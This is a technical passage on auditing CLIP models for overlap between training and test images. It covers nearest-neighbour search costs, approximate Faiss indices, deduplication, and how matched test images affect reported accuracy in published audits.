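An auditor needs $s_{\text{test}}$ to count how many test images leaked, or to see whether CLIP does better on test images that have close neighbours in the training set. Cleaning a training set requires $s_{\text{train}}$ instead. With a threshold of 0.95, $s_{\text{test}}$ would reveal only copy A of the retriever sketch, and deleting A would leave B in place, whereas $s_{\text{train}}$ flags both. Mayilvahanan and colleagues use $s_{\text{train}}$ to rank training images for near-pruning, which removes the images most similar to a test set first, and for far-pruning, which starts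 with the least similar.

Neither maximum is enough for removing highly similar images, because each test image has its own threshold, which is its similarity to its closest ImageNet training image. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 for the retriever and 0.50 for the teapot. C's closest test image is the retriever, at 0.62, which is below the retriever's threshold. But C's similarity to the teapot is 0.58, which is above the teapot's threshold, so C must be removed. The search therefore has to return, for each test image, every training image above its threshold, and a list of the 100 nearest may be too short. For ImageNet-Sketch, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed 8.3 million images, or about 164 for every test sketch.

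### What an exact search costs

An exact search compares every test image with every training image. An embedding of 512 half-precision numbers takes up 1,024 bytes, so 400 million of them take up about 410 GB. The 50,000 embeddings for ImageNet-Val need only 51 MB. Comparing two embeddings takes 512 multiplications and about as many additions, which gives

$$50{,}000 \times 400{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \approx 2 \times 10^{16} \text{ operations.}$$

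Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can do up to 19.5 trillion single-precision operations a second, according to *The Faiss Library* (Douze, Guzhva and colleagues, 2024). The search would take about 18 minutes at that rate, or 35 minutes at half of it. In half precision, the chip's peak is 312 trillion operations a second, and at a third of that speed the arithmetic would take a little over three minutes. Reading 410 GB from a disk at 2 GB a second takes about as long. Searching for all six test sets, which have about 167,000 images in total, would take a bit more than three times the arithmetic but no more reading.

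The training embeddings don't fit in one chip's memory, so the program loads perhaps a million at a time, multiplies them by the matrix of test embeddings, and updates a running list of the best matches. Saving all 20 trillion similarities would take 40 TB. Instead, in one pass, the program can keep the 100 most similar training images for each test image and the most similar test image for each training image. For highly similar images, it also has to save every pair whose similarity is above the test image's threshold.

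Making the embeddings takes much longer than searching them. *clip-retrieval*, a popular tool for this, can embed 1,500 images a second on an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card, according to its PyPI page. At that speed, 400 million images would take about three days, not counting the time to download them.

Exact search is this efficient only when many queries are run together. Looking up one image still requires reading all 410 GB, which takes over three minutes at the same disk speed, but a program with 50,000 queries can read the data once for all of them. Douze and colleagues advise against building an index if the number of queries is below the square root of the size of the collection. For 400 million images that is 20,000 queries, so ImageNet-V2 falls below the limit and ImageNet-Val above it. Their advice is for ordinary processors, though, and an exact search for ImageNet-Val is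 easily practical on a graphics chip.

### How approximate search works

An auditor without a suitable chip, or one who wants to look up single images interactively, can use an approximate index. The usual tool is Faiss, Meta's open-source library, which Douze and colleagues describe. A typical Faiss index for a collection of this size combines cells, compressed codes and re-ranking.

Before any search, the program groups the embeddings into $K$ cells with k-means, an algorithm that places $K$ centres and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. To look up a test image, it compares the image with the centres and then searches only the $P$ nearest cells. If all the cells are the same size, the number of comparisons is

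$$K + P \cdot \frac{N}{K}$$

where $N$ is the number of training images. With 400 million images in 100,000 cells, each cell holds 4,000. Searching 25 cells takes 100,000 comparisons with the centres and another 100,000 with the images, or 200,000 in total, which is 2,000 times fewer than an exact search. The price is that the index will miss a copy if it lies in a cell that the program doesn't open. Raising $P$ makes this rarer and the search slower.

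The program can also compress the embeddings so that they fit in memory. Product quantisation, the most common method, cuts each embedding into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a list of typical pieces. If a 512-number embedding is cut into 64 pieces and each list has 256 entries, each piece takes one byte. The embedding shrinks from 1,024 bytes to 64, and the whole collection from 410 GB to about 26 GB. But similarities computed from the compressed embeddings are estimates, so a pair whose true similarity is 0.96 might score 0.93 and fall below a threshold of 0.95.

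Re-ranking corrects this. The program uses the codes to shortlist, say, 1,000 training images, then fetches their full embeddings and computes the exact similarities. An auditor should apply a threshold only to these exact values. Re-ranking can't recover an image that is missing from the shortlist.

AutoFaiss chooses the type of index and its settings automatically. According to its PyPI page, it can index 200 million embeddings in three hours with 15 GB of memory, and then answer a query in about 10 milliseconds. By default it targets at most 10 milliseconds per query and an index of at most 32 GB, and finds the settings with the best recall within those limits. These defaults suit a search website, but an auditor with 50,000 queries would need only about eight minutes at that speed and can usually let each query take much longer.

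### Measuring what the index misses

An index's recall is the share of the true nearest neighbours, by the chosen descriptor, that it returns. This is different from the recall of a copy threshold. Douze and colleagues use $n$-recall@$k$ for the fraction of the $n$ true nearest neighbours that appear among the first $k$ results. An auditor can take 1,000 random test images, find their nearest neighbours with an exact search, and compare these with the index's results. If the index puts the true nearest neighbour first for 930 of the images, its 1-recall@1 is 0.93. With re-ranking, the figure that matters is recall at the length of the shortlist, such as 1-recall@1000 for a shortlist of 1,000.

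Average recall over random test images may be a poor measure of how well an index finds copies, because most test images have none. An embedding that is almost identical to the test image's will probably be in the same cell, so an index may find 99% of close copies even if it finds only 90% of nearest neighbours in general. It is likely to find a smaller share of heavily edited copies. It is better to report recall separately for each band of similarity, and to include enough high-similarity images to estimate recall for them.

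If a threshold catches 72% of the real copies and the index finds 90% of the pairs above that threshold, the audit finds about 65% of the copies, because the two rates multiply.

### Where searches have gone wrong

Ramos and colleagues used AutoFaiss to build one index for each of their collections, but found that a single index over all of LAION-400M retrieved poorly. They instead built a separate index for every million of its images, about 407 in total.

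AutoFaiss's default limits may explain the problem, if the search used them. With 400 million images, a 32 GB index has room for only 80 bytes per image, so it has to compress the embeddings heavily. Splitting the collection into partitions of a million images leaves room for 32,000 bytes per image, which requires no compression. It also gives each query up to 10 milliseconds in every partition, or about four seconds in all. Splitting therefore probably helped largely because it allowed more memory and computation. An exact search would have avoided the problem.

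Their other difficulty, the mismatch between LAION's published embeddings and those from OpenAI's code, is more dangerous because the search still returns plausible neighbours. If the mismatch lowers every similarity by 0.03, an exact copy scores 0.97 and falls below a threshold of 0.98. An auditor can detect this by downloading a few hundred training images, embedding them again, and comparing the results with the published embeddings. The similarities should be almost exactly 1. A handful of very low scores probably means the pictures behind those links have changed, while slightly low scores for nearly all the images probably mean the preprocessing is wrong.

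Missing images also lower the count. Mayilvahanan and colleagues lost about 9% of LAION-400M to dead links, but Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) could collect only 233 million of its images, or 56%, for *SemDeDup*. If links die at random, a search of that smaller set would miss 44% of the test images with one copy in the original, but only about 8% of those with three. Published embeddings don't have this problem, because LAION computed them while the links still worked.

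Planted copies can reveal many of these faults. Gadre and colleagues, whose pipeline flagged all of ImageNet's training images, used the same run to check their CLIP embeddings by classifying the images with them. Two CLIP models reached accuracies of 63.36% and 75.54%, which matched the CLIP paper. The classification check would have exposed a serious preprocessing error that the duplicate check missed, though perhaps not a small shift in similarity. In an audit of LAION, it makes sense to plant at least one known copy in every partition to reveal whether the program has skipped a file.

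### Duplicates inside the training set

Image collections from the web contain many duplicates, which affect both searching and retraining. Abbas and colleagues studied LAION-440M, a filtered subset of LAION-2B. They call two images duplicates if their cosine similarity is at least $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.00095, 30% of the images had a duplicate, and with $\varepsilon$ at 0.03, half did. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. If a test image resembles a picture this common, copies of that picture can leave no room for other matches in the shortlist.

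This definition also helps interpret "a distance below 0.05" in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' count of near-duplicates. They cite Abbas and colleagues for that rule, so the distance is most likely one minus the cosine similarity, and their threshold would be a cosine similarity of 0.95.

Finding duplicates within a set is a much bigger job than finding copies of test images, because every training image is a query. For LAION-440M it would take about $1.9 \times 10^{17}$ comparisons, nearly 10,000 times as many as the search for ImageNet-Val. SemDeDup, the method that Abbas and colleagues introduced, avoids most of them:

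1. Embed every image with CLIP.
2. Group the embeddings into 50,000 clusters with k-means.
3. Compare all pairs within each cluster, and treat those above the threshold as duplicates.
4. From each group of duplicates, keep the image that is least similar to the cluster's centre and delete the rest.

Comparing images only within clusters takes about $4.6 \times 10^{12}$ comparisons, some 40,000 times fewer than comparing every pair. The whole procedure used 110 GPU-hours, compared with 11,541 for training CLIP on the full set. It can miss duplicates that fall in different clusters, just as an approximate index can miss a copy in a cell it doesn't search. Missing these duplicates seems to matter little for training. When Abbas and colleagues cut the set to 40% of its size using 10,000, 50,000 or 70,000 clusters, the models' ImageNet accuracy differed by about half a point. Removing half the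 data lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 68.3%.

The same clusters can also be used for search. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports that Nvidia used clustered embeddings to remove about 30% of the video clips from a training set, then built a search engine for the set from the same embeddings and clusters.

SemDeDup ignores captions, which is a drawback for studying leaks. If the training set has two copies of a test sketch, one captioned "pencil drawing of a retriever" and the other "IMG_0412", SemDeDup may keep either. Gadre and colleagues instead kept the copy in their own data whose caption best matched the image according to CLIP, which would usually preserve the informative caption.

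Mayilvahanan and colleagues wrote their own version of SemDeDup and used it to reduce their 377 million images to 199.8 million. They used the smaller set, which they call LAION-200M, as the starting point for their retraining experiments because training many CLIP models on the full set would have taken too much compute. Training on the smaller set lowered accuracy only slightly, from 62.9% to 62.1% on ImageNet-Val and from 49.4% to 48.6% on ImageNet-Sketch.

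Because LAION-200M is deduplicated, those experiments measure the effect of having similar images in the training data better than the effect of repeating them. A model trained for 32 passes over a set with forty copies of a sketch processes that sketch 1,280 times, but after deduplication it may process it only 32 times. The small fall in accuracy on sketches suggests that repetition doesn't matter much for the overall score, though it could still matter for the few sketches that had many copies.

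### What an auditor can search now

Access to LAION's data has become more complicated since most of this work began. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a later set of more than five billion pairs, contained links to child sexual abuse images. LAION then withdrew both LAION-5B and LAION-400M. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a version of LAION-5B without 2,236 suspect links that it had removed with the help of child-protection organisations. Removing so few links has almost no effect on a count of near-duplicates, and dead links cause far more error.

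Re-LAION-5B replaces LAION-5B, however, and the models in the studies by Mayilvahanan and Ramos were trained on LAION-400M. The original embeddings and indices for LAION-400M may no longer be available. The same is true of the public search page and downloadable index that LAION's *CLIP-Retrieval Update* announced for a later collection. Old lists of links may still include illegal material, which is a good reason not to download images from them in bulk.

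Gadre and colleagues released CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs, with links, captions, embeddings from two CLIP models, and a checksum for each image that shows whether the picture behind its link has changed. The 512-number embeddings would take up about 13 TB in half precision, and a single A100 running at its peak single-precision speed would need a little over nine hours to do an exact search for ImageNet-Val. Gadre and colleagues had already removed the copies of test images that they could detect, so a search for copies would mostly find the ones their detector missed. CommonPool is more useful for finding images that are highly similar but not copies. Its smallest version, a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, is convenient for testing a search program.

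Outsiders can't search the training data of OpenAI's CLIP. Ramos and colleagues note that developers of models that combine images and text often don't fully disclose their training data, which usually makes it impossible to identify the leaked images. The researchers therefore tested the effect of leaks on CLIP's accuracy using an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION.

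## Comparing accuracy on matched and unmatched test images

After a search has matched test images to training images, the easiest way to estimate how the matches affected the score is to split the test set in two. The overlap subset has the test images with a match in the training data, and the clean subset has the rest. The auditor then compares the model's scores on the two subsets. This needs no retraining and takes only minutes if the model's predictions are already saved. But the matches are only one possible cause of a difference between the two scores.

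### The inflation formula

Let $p$ be the share of test images in the overlap subset. Accuracy on the full test set is a weighted average of the accuracies on the two subsets:

$$A_{\text{all}} = p\,A_{\text{overlap}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}}$$

Subtracting $A_{\text{clean}}$ from both sides gives the inflation, which is the usual estimate of how much the matches raised the score:

$$A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{clean}} = p\,(A_{\text{overlap}} - A_{\text{clean}})$$

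Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, of which 40 have a match. A model gets 32 of the matched images right (80%) and 576 of the other 960 (60%). Its accuracy on the full set is 60.8%, so the matched images inflate its score by 0.8 points over its accuracy on the unmatched images, or 4% of the 20-point gap.

The formula also limits how large the inflation can be. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, and the CLIP model trained on it gets 49.4% of the full set right. If it got every matched sketch right, its accuracy on the others would be 47.8%, and the inflation would be 1.6 points. The true effect could be larger, up to about 3 points, only if a model trained without the near-duplicates would have done worse on the matched sketches than on the others.

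Test images whose copies the detector misses stay in the clean subset and raise its accuracy. Suppose 3% of test images have copies, and the copies add 10 points to accuracy on those images, or 0.3 points to the full score. A detector with 45% recall leaves more than half of these images in the clean subset, so the full score exceeds the clean subset's accuracy by only about 0.13 points.

False matches do less harm to this estimate. If half of the flagged images have no copy in the training data but are otherwise typical, the measured overlap share is twice the true share and the measured accuracy gap is half the true gap, so their product, the estimated inflation, stays the same. The measured gap is still misleadingly small, and the estimated inflation will also be wrong if the false matches are unusually easy or hard.

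### OpenAI's audit of 35 test sets

OpenAI used this method for the audit in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. For each test set, the researchers ran their copy detector, looked through the nearest neighbours it found, and set a threshold by hand to keep precision high. They then scored CLIP's largest ResNet, RN50x64, on the full test set and on the matched and unmatched subsets.

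*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* detected no overlap for nine of the 35 test sets. The median overlap was 2.2% and the mean was 3.2%. Including the overlapping images changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven test sets.

The largest inflation was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a test of recognising bird species, where 12.1% of the images had a match. Dividing 0.6 by 12.1% implies that CLIP scored about 5 points higher on the matched images than on the others. Country211, a test of identifying the country where a photograph was taken, had the largest overlap, at 21.5%. But its inflation was only 0.2 points, which implies a gap of about 1 point.

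Many overlap subsets were small, so OpenAI also tested whether the gaps could be due to chance. They used a one-sided binomial test, which assumes the model's true accuracy is its accuracy on the clean subset and computes the probability that it would do at least as well on the overlap subset by chance. Six test sets showed a significant improvement. Running the test on many test sets will produce some false positives, so OpenAI also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Only two of the seven test sets with inflation above 0.1 points remained significant.

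As a second check, OpenAI computed 99.5% Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give the range of true accuracies compatible with the number of correct answers in a subset. For five test sets, the interval excluded a difference of zero between accuracy on matched and unmatched images. CLIP did worse on the matched images in two of those five.

The audit is good evidence that detected copies had little effect on CLIP's overall scores. It is weaker evidence about what CLIP learns from a copy, because the accuracy gaps between matched and unmatched images on individual test sets reached about 20 points in both directions.

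### A 14-point gap and a 0.64-point inflation

Ramos and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in 2025 and reached a more worrying conclusion. They tested a LAION-trained OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 model on ImageNet-Val, using two thresholds for a match.

| Subset of ImageNet-Val | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 50,000 | 54.18% |
| Matches at 0.98 or above | 271 | 60.15% |
| All other images | 49,729 | 54.15% |
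| Matches at 0.95 or above | 2,281 | 67.65% |
| All other images | 47,719 | 53.54% |

The size of the last subset, 47,719, is a correction. The published table gives it as 2,281, the same as the matched subset, but the two subsets have to add up to 50,000. The accuracies also fit the corrected size, since 67.65% of 2,281 plus 53.54% of 47,719 equals 54.18% of 50,000.

At the lower threshold, the model did 14.11 points better on matched images. Ramos and colleagues say this strongly suggests that the model benefits from having seen leaked images in training. But matched images were only 4.56% of the test set, so the inflation was

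$$0.0456 \times 14.11 \approx 0.64 \text{ points.}$$

Accuracy is much higher on matched images than on unmatched ones, but this raises the overall score only slightly. OpenAI emphasised the small effect on the score, while Ramos and colleagues emphasised the large gap, so the two audits can seem to disagree even though their results are fairly similar. An inflation of 0.64 points could change the order of two models whose scores differ by half a point, but it couldn't explain much of the 22-point difference between CLIP and a ResNet-101 on sketches.

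The 14-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 2,281 images, the 99.5% interval for accuracy on the matched images runs from about 65% to 70%, far above 53.54%. The evidence is much weaker at the higher threshold. A model with a true accuracy of 54.15% would have about a 3% chance of getting at least 163 of 271 images right. The 99.5% interval there runs from roughly 51% to 69%, which includes 54.15%, so the result would fail OpenAI's interval check.

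The model also did worse on the closer matches. If the 2,281 images include the 271 near-perfect matches, as seems likely, the model got about 69% of the other 2,010 right, compared with 60% of the 271. If training on copies were the main cause of the gap, the closest matches should benefit at least as much. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the kinds of images that have close neighbours on the web.

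Another reason for caution is that Ramos and colleagues' model scored 54.18% on the full test set, while *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports 62.9% for a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. Different prompts or software settings could explain the difference, but it would be worth checking whether the gap between matched and unmatched images is the same under the standard settings.

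Cherti and colleagues, who developed OpenCLIP, had done a smaller audit. Using perceptual hashes, they found matches in LAION-400M for 3.80% of the images in ImageNet-R and 5.15% of those in ImageNet-Sketch. When they removed these images from the test sets, the accuracy of a much larger model, ViT-H/14, fell from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R and rose from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch. These changes imply that the model was about 3 percentage points more accurate on matched images than on unmatched ones in ImageNet-R, and slightly less accurate on matched images in ImageNet-Sketch.

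This audit probably understates the effect. The search for matches covered only LAION-400M, but the ViT-H/14 model was trained on LAION-2B, a separately collected dataset several times larger. Some images in the clean subset may therefore have had copies in the model's training data. Cherti and colleagues also note that their hash tended to falsely match pictures with uniform backgrounds, and show examples from ImageNet-Sketch.

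### Finding the right caption

Ramos and colleagues also tested their OpenCLIP model on retrieval, which meant finding a photograph's own caption among the 31,783 captions in Flickr30k. They drew 200 photographs from each subset ten times. For photographs with a match at 0.98 or above, the model ranked the right caption first 45.6% of the time and in the top ten 79.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% and 66.2% for the remaining photographs. The differences were much smaller at the lower threshold, where the model ranked the right caption first for 34.9% of matched photographs and 33.1% of the rest, and in the top ten for 68.3% and 63.8%.

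This looks more like an effect of copying, because the closest matches had the largest advantage. Having seen a copy may also help more with retrieval than with classification. A model can recognise a dog without having learned anything about that photograph, but picking one caption out of thousands depends on details that a copy's caption might mention.

The scores on closely matched photographs varied less between repeats than the scores on unmatched ones. This may be because the repeats used most of the same photographs. The published rates imply that only about 230 photographs in Flickr30k had a match at 0.98 or above, and each repeat drew 200 of them. The expected spread in the first-place figure from this alone is about 1.3 points, close to the 1.2 points reported. This explanation is simpler than that of Ramos and colleagues, who take the lower variation as a probable sign that the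 model is familiar with the leaked images. The spread between repeats also understates the uncertainty in the 45.6%, which is about 6 points either way because so few photographs had a match. The advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Why matched images can be easier or harder

Test images that appear on many websites are not a random sample of the test set. They may include more product photographs, landmarks and other clear pictures of a single subject, and CLIP would probably do well on these even if it had never trained on a copy. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) report an extreme case in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, where 34 of the 50 test images in ImageNet's "planetarium" class show the same building in Buenos Aires. A web crawl is likely to contain many similar photographs of that building, which could count as matches under a lenient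 threshold.

Ramos and colleagues compared the 2,281 matched images, on which the model got 67.65%, with a random subset of the same size, on which it got 54.84%. This shows that the small size of the matched subset doesn't explain its higher score. The comparison doesn't test whether matched images are easier, because a random subset has the same mix of easy and hard images as the full test set.

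Matched images can also be harder to classify. In Kinetics-700, a collection of short videos of human actions, OpenAI found that many of the matches were black frames between scenes. These frames show no action, so CLIP's accuracy appeared to be 20 points lower on the overlap subset. The images in CIFAR-100 have such low resolution that the detector falsely matched many small objects, such as birds and planes. Any difference in accuracy there could come from the mix of classes among the false matches. OpenAI points out that differences in difficulty or class mix can hide an effect of copying as well as mimic one.

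A real copy may also have a caption that doesn't give the answer. Country211's photographs come from YFCC100M, a Flickr collection that was partly included in OpenAI's training data, which explains the large overlap. But OpenAI found that the captions of the matched photographs often didn't mention the location. The small gap on Country211 therefore doesn't show that CLIP benefits little from copies whose captions do give the answer.

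### Copies with conflicting labels

ImageNet's training set is an unusual test because nearly all its exact copies of test images have labels that would be marked wrong on the test. Kisel and colleagues compared candidate images pixel by pixel and found exact training copies of 797 images in ImageNet-Val. Every one had a different label in the training set, as *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) had also found. Of the 789 images that Ramos and colleagues matched at 0.98 or above, 98.6% had conflicting labels.

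The pattern probably comes from how ImageNet's builders removed duplicates. If they removed copies within a class but not between classes, the remaining copies would appear under two labels. The looser matches fit this explanation, since a check for exact copies would miss them. About 90% of the roughly 890 images that Ramos and colleagues matched at 0.95 but not at 0.98 had the same label in both sets.

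Ramos and colleagues found the low scores that memorising these labels would produce. A ResNet-50 classified 30.16% of the 789 images correctly, compared with 81.18% of the rest. A ResNet-152 classified 31.69% correctly, compared with 83.65% of the rest. Both networks correctly classified all 11 images whose labels agreed. They conclude that the networks memorised leaked images.

But memorisation can't explain the whole 50-point gap. Kisel and colleagues also tested an OpenCLIP model, which wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels. Dropping the 797 images raised the OpenCLIP model's accuracy from 84.61% to 85.27%, and raised the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet, from 85.56% to 86.51%. Each model's accuracy on the 797 images follows from these figures.

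| Model | Trained on ImageNet's labels | Images with exact copies | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | 30% | 81% |
| ResNet-152 | yes | 32% | 84% |
| EfficientNetV2 | yes | about 27% | 87% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | no | about 44% | 85% |

OpenCLIP also does badly on these images. A picture that people have put in two classes usually fits both or has one wrong label. ImageNet has separate classes for laptops and notebook computers, for example, and a model that can't tell which label the test uses will be wrong about half the time. EfficientNetV2's accuracy drops about 18 points more than OpenCLIP's on the copied images. That difference is a better estimate of the harm from the conflicting labels than the full gap of about 60 points, although the two models differ in many other ways.

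The near-perfect results on looser matches with the same label are also hard to interpret. A ResNet-50 got 96% of these right, but a test image whose closest training image has the right label is probably a typical example of its class. Kisel and colleagues reviewed candidates by hand and found 269 test images with near-duplicates in the training set, mostly with consistent labels. Their published scores imply that EfficientNetV2 and OpenCLIP both classified about 80% of those 269 images correctly. If near-duplicates gave a large advantage, EfficientNetV2 should have done noticeably better than OpenCLIP.

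ImageNet's copies therefore lower the scores of ImageNet-trained models. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), by Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, reports the same effect: the accuracy of a network trained only on ImageNet rose from 80.3% to 81.3% when 879 near-duplicates were removed from the test set. An auditor who assumes that copies can only raise accuracy might mistake this negative inflation for an error.

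### Controls that need no retraining

An auditor can make the two subsets more comparable by taking classes into account. For each class $k$, let $w_k$ be its share of the matched images and $C_k$ the model's accuracy on unmatched images of that class. The adjusted baseline is

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \sum_k w_k\,C_k$$

and it replaces $A_{\text{clean}}$ in the gap. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of unmatched landmarks and dogs, and a model gets 80% of the landmarks and 40% of the dogs right, or 60% overall. If 80% of the matched images are landmarks, the adjusted baseline is 72%. An accuracy of 74% on matched images then means a gap of 2 points instead of 14. This removes differences between classes but not within them, so a clear photograph of a landmark still counts the same as a blurry one.

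A second model can help with differences within classes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, used two models to study programs that learn to grade image captions from human ratings. One training set contained 68.4% of the samples in another group's test set, usually with exactly the same ratings. They trained each grader with and without the duplicated samples and compared the change on those samples with the change on samples whose images were new to it. In terms of accuracy, their estimate is

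$$I = \left(O_{\text{with}} - O_{\text{without}}\right) - \left(C_{\text{with}} - C_{\text{without}}\right)$$

where $O$ is performance on duplicated samples and $C$ is performance on the new ones. If the duplicated samples are simply easier, they are easier for both models, and the difference cancels out. A model that is worse overall because it had less training data loses accuracy on both groups, and this cancels out too.

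The results depended on the grader. Pearl gained only on the duplicated samples, and its gain grew with every pass over the training data, while DENEB gained less than one point. Zhang and colleagues found that duplicates helped more when the model could memorise more and when the training set repeated a sample more often. The design carries over to CLIP, but the sizes of these effects don't, because CLIP is a very different kind of model.

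Zhang and colleagues retrained their models, but an auditor can make a rougher comparison with existing ones. For ImageNet-Val and LAION, a good second model would be a CLIP trained on CommonPool, from which Gadre and colleagues removed copies of test images. If that model also did about 14 points better on the 2,281 matched images, those images would just be easier. If its gap were only 4 points, training on the matches would be a plausible cause of the other 10. The two models should have the same architecture and similar overall accuracy, because a gap in percentage points tends to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

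Recording which matching captions name the class allows one more comparison. If copies help because CLIP learns the answer from their captions, the gap should be larger for test images with captions that name the class. However, people may be more likely to name an object when the picture shows it clearly, so these images may also be easier to classify. Testing a second model on both groups would help rule that out.

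### Where to remove the matches

Removing matches from the training data before training is the only way to keep the model from learning from them. It works only for matches the detector finds and test sets the developers know about in advance. OpenAI decided against it because, for every new test set, it would have had to either do an expensive retraining or report a score inflated by an unknown amount.

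Gadre and colleagues chose this option because they were building a dataset for other people to train on, with a fixed list of test sets. They removed about 470 million of the 16.8 billion images they had downloaded, or 2.8%. Their test sets had about 700,000 images, so they removed an average of several hundred training images per test image. Some pictures are very common on the web, but many of the removed images were probably false matches.

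Removing matches from the test set works for any model whose training data the auditor can search, and it takes little extra work. But the clean subset may be easier or harder than the original test set, and it differs from model to model. If one model's training data matches 2,000 test images and another's matches 500, their clean scores are for different sets of images. The auditor can compare the models fairly by dropping every image that matches either training set and scoring both models on the rest.

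In the published comparisons, whether matching images are removed from the training set or the test set has made little difference to overall scores. Kolesnikov and colleagues removed fewer than 50,000 matching images from JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million, and saw no drastic change when they trained their largest model without them. When they kept the matches in training and instead dropped 6,470 near-duplicates from ImageNet-Val, the model's accuracy went from 87.8% to 87.9%.

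*LiT* (2021), by Zhai, Wang and colleagues, reports a similar result for a model closer to CLIP. Their training data had 2.6 million images that matched 76,000 test images. Accuracy on ImageNet was 70.2% with or without those training images, averaged over three runs. It was 69.9% when they also removed matches to the benchmarks' training images. However, they trained only the text encoder, using an already fixed image encoder whose own training data contained no detected copies of the test images. In CLIP both encoders learn from every pair, so a copy of a test image can affect accuracy through either one.

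Ramos and colleagues recommend removing leaked images from the training set, or from the test set if that isn't possible. For an existing model, it seems better to report the full score, the clean score, the accuracy on matched images, and the number of images in each subset. The full score keeps the result comparable with older work, and the other figures let readers calculate the inflation and judge whether the gap could be due to chance. Publishing the list of matched images would let other researchers test a second model on the same split.

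## How accuracy changes with similarity to the training set

Splitting a test set at a threshold treats all unmatched images alike. With a threshold of 0.95, a sketch whose closest training image scores 0.94 goes into the same subset as one whose closest scores 0.40. The search already gives every test image a nearest-neighbour similarity, so an auditor can plot accuracy against it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this for CLIP, then removed training images and trained new models to see whether similarity affected accuracy.

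### Accuracy in bins of similarity

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured each test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, grouped the images into bins 0.05 wide, and computed CLIP's accuracy in each bin. On ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy rose from 35% in the bin around 0.38, where the sketches have no real counterpart in the training data, to 69% in the bin just below 1, where they have copies.

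LAION-400M is much closer to some test sets than ImageNet's training set is. The most common nearest-neighbour similarity for sketches is about 0.8 in LAION-400M but 0.65 in ImageNet's training set, where the neighbours are mostly ordinary photographs of the same class. LAION-400M has the closer neighbour for 98% of the sketches and 88% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, but for only 17% of the photographs in ImageNet-Val. For ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the two training sets have similar distributions of nearest-neighbour similarity. CLIP's largest leads in accuracy over a ResNet-101 are on the two test sets to which LAION-400M is much closer, 34 points on renditions and 22 on sketches, so similarity may explain these leads.

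The same trend appears on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, where Mayilvahanan and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.9 to 1.0 between a bin's similarity and its accuracy. A value of 1.0 means that every bin has a higher accuracy than the bin with the next-lower similarity. They also found a strong correlation in two tests unrelated to ImageNet, one of classifying photographed celebrities as male or female and the other of classifying birds as landbirds or waterbirds.

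These correlations are so high partly because averaging over a bin removes the differences between its images. Suppose a test set had only the least similar and most similar bins, with equal numbers of sketches in each. The correlation between the bins' similarity and accuracy would be perfect, but the correlation between a sketch's bin and whether CLIP classifies that sketch correctly would be only 0.34. Nearest-neighbour similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether CLIP will classify any one image correctly, even though it predicts average accuracy well.

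The top bin also gives an estimate of the inflation. The bins probably have edges at multiples of 0.05, since 0.38 is roughly the midpoint of 0.35 and 0.40. The top bin would then cover similarities above 0.95 and contain the 1,553 sketches with near-duplicates. If the 69% comes from the model that scores 49.4% on the full set, these sketches raise its score by about 0.6 points, which is close to the inflation Ramos and colleagues' figures imply for ImageNet-Val.

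CLIP's accuracy on the sketches least similar to its training data is 35%, which is still higher than the ResNet-101's 28% on all sketches. Even if similarity caused the whole trend, CLIP would lose only about 14 points of its 22-point lead if every sketch were as dissimilar to the training data as these. This estimate is rough because the lowest bin probably has few sketches. With 50 sketches, the 95% interval around the 35% would be about 13 points either way.

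### Why the trend doesn't show cause

Like matched test images, sketches with close neighbours in the training data may be easier to classify. Suppose CLIP gets 70% of clear drawings and 30% of cluttered ones right, regardless of what is in the training data. If 90% of the sketches in a high-similarity bin are clear, compared with 20% in a low-similarity bin, accuracy is 66% in the first and 38% in the second. This 28-point difference would account for most of the observed rise, even though similarity has no effect on accuracy in this example.

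The number of training pairs about a subject is another possible cause. The closest of 100,000 retriever pictures will usually be more similar to a test image than the closest of 100, and CLIP also learns the word "retriever" better from 100,000 pairs.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how accuracy on a concept changes with how often it appears in the training data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and, for each one, counted the training pairs in which the concept appeared in both the caption and the tags an automatic tagger assigned to the image. Each tenfold increase in pairs raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. For a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, average accuracy was 46% for concepts with 1 to 10 pairs and 65% for those with 1,000 to 10,000.

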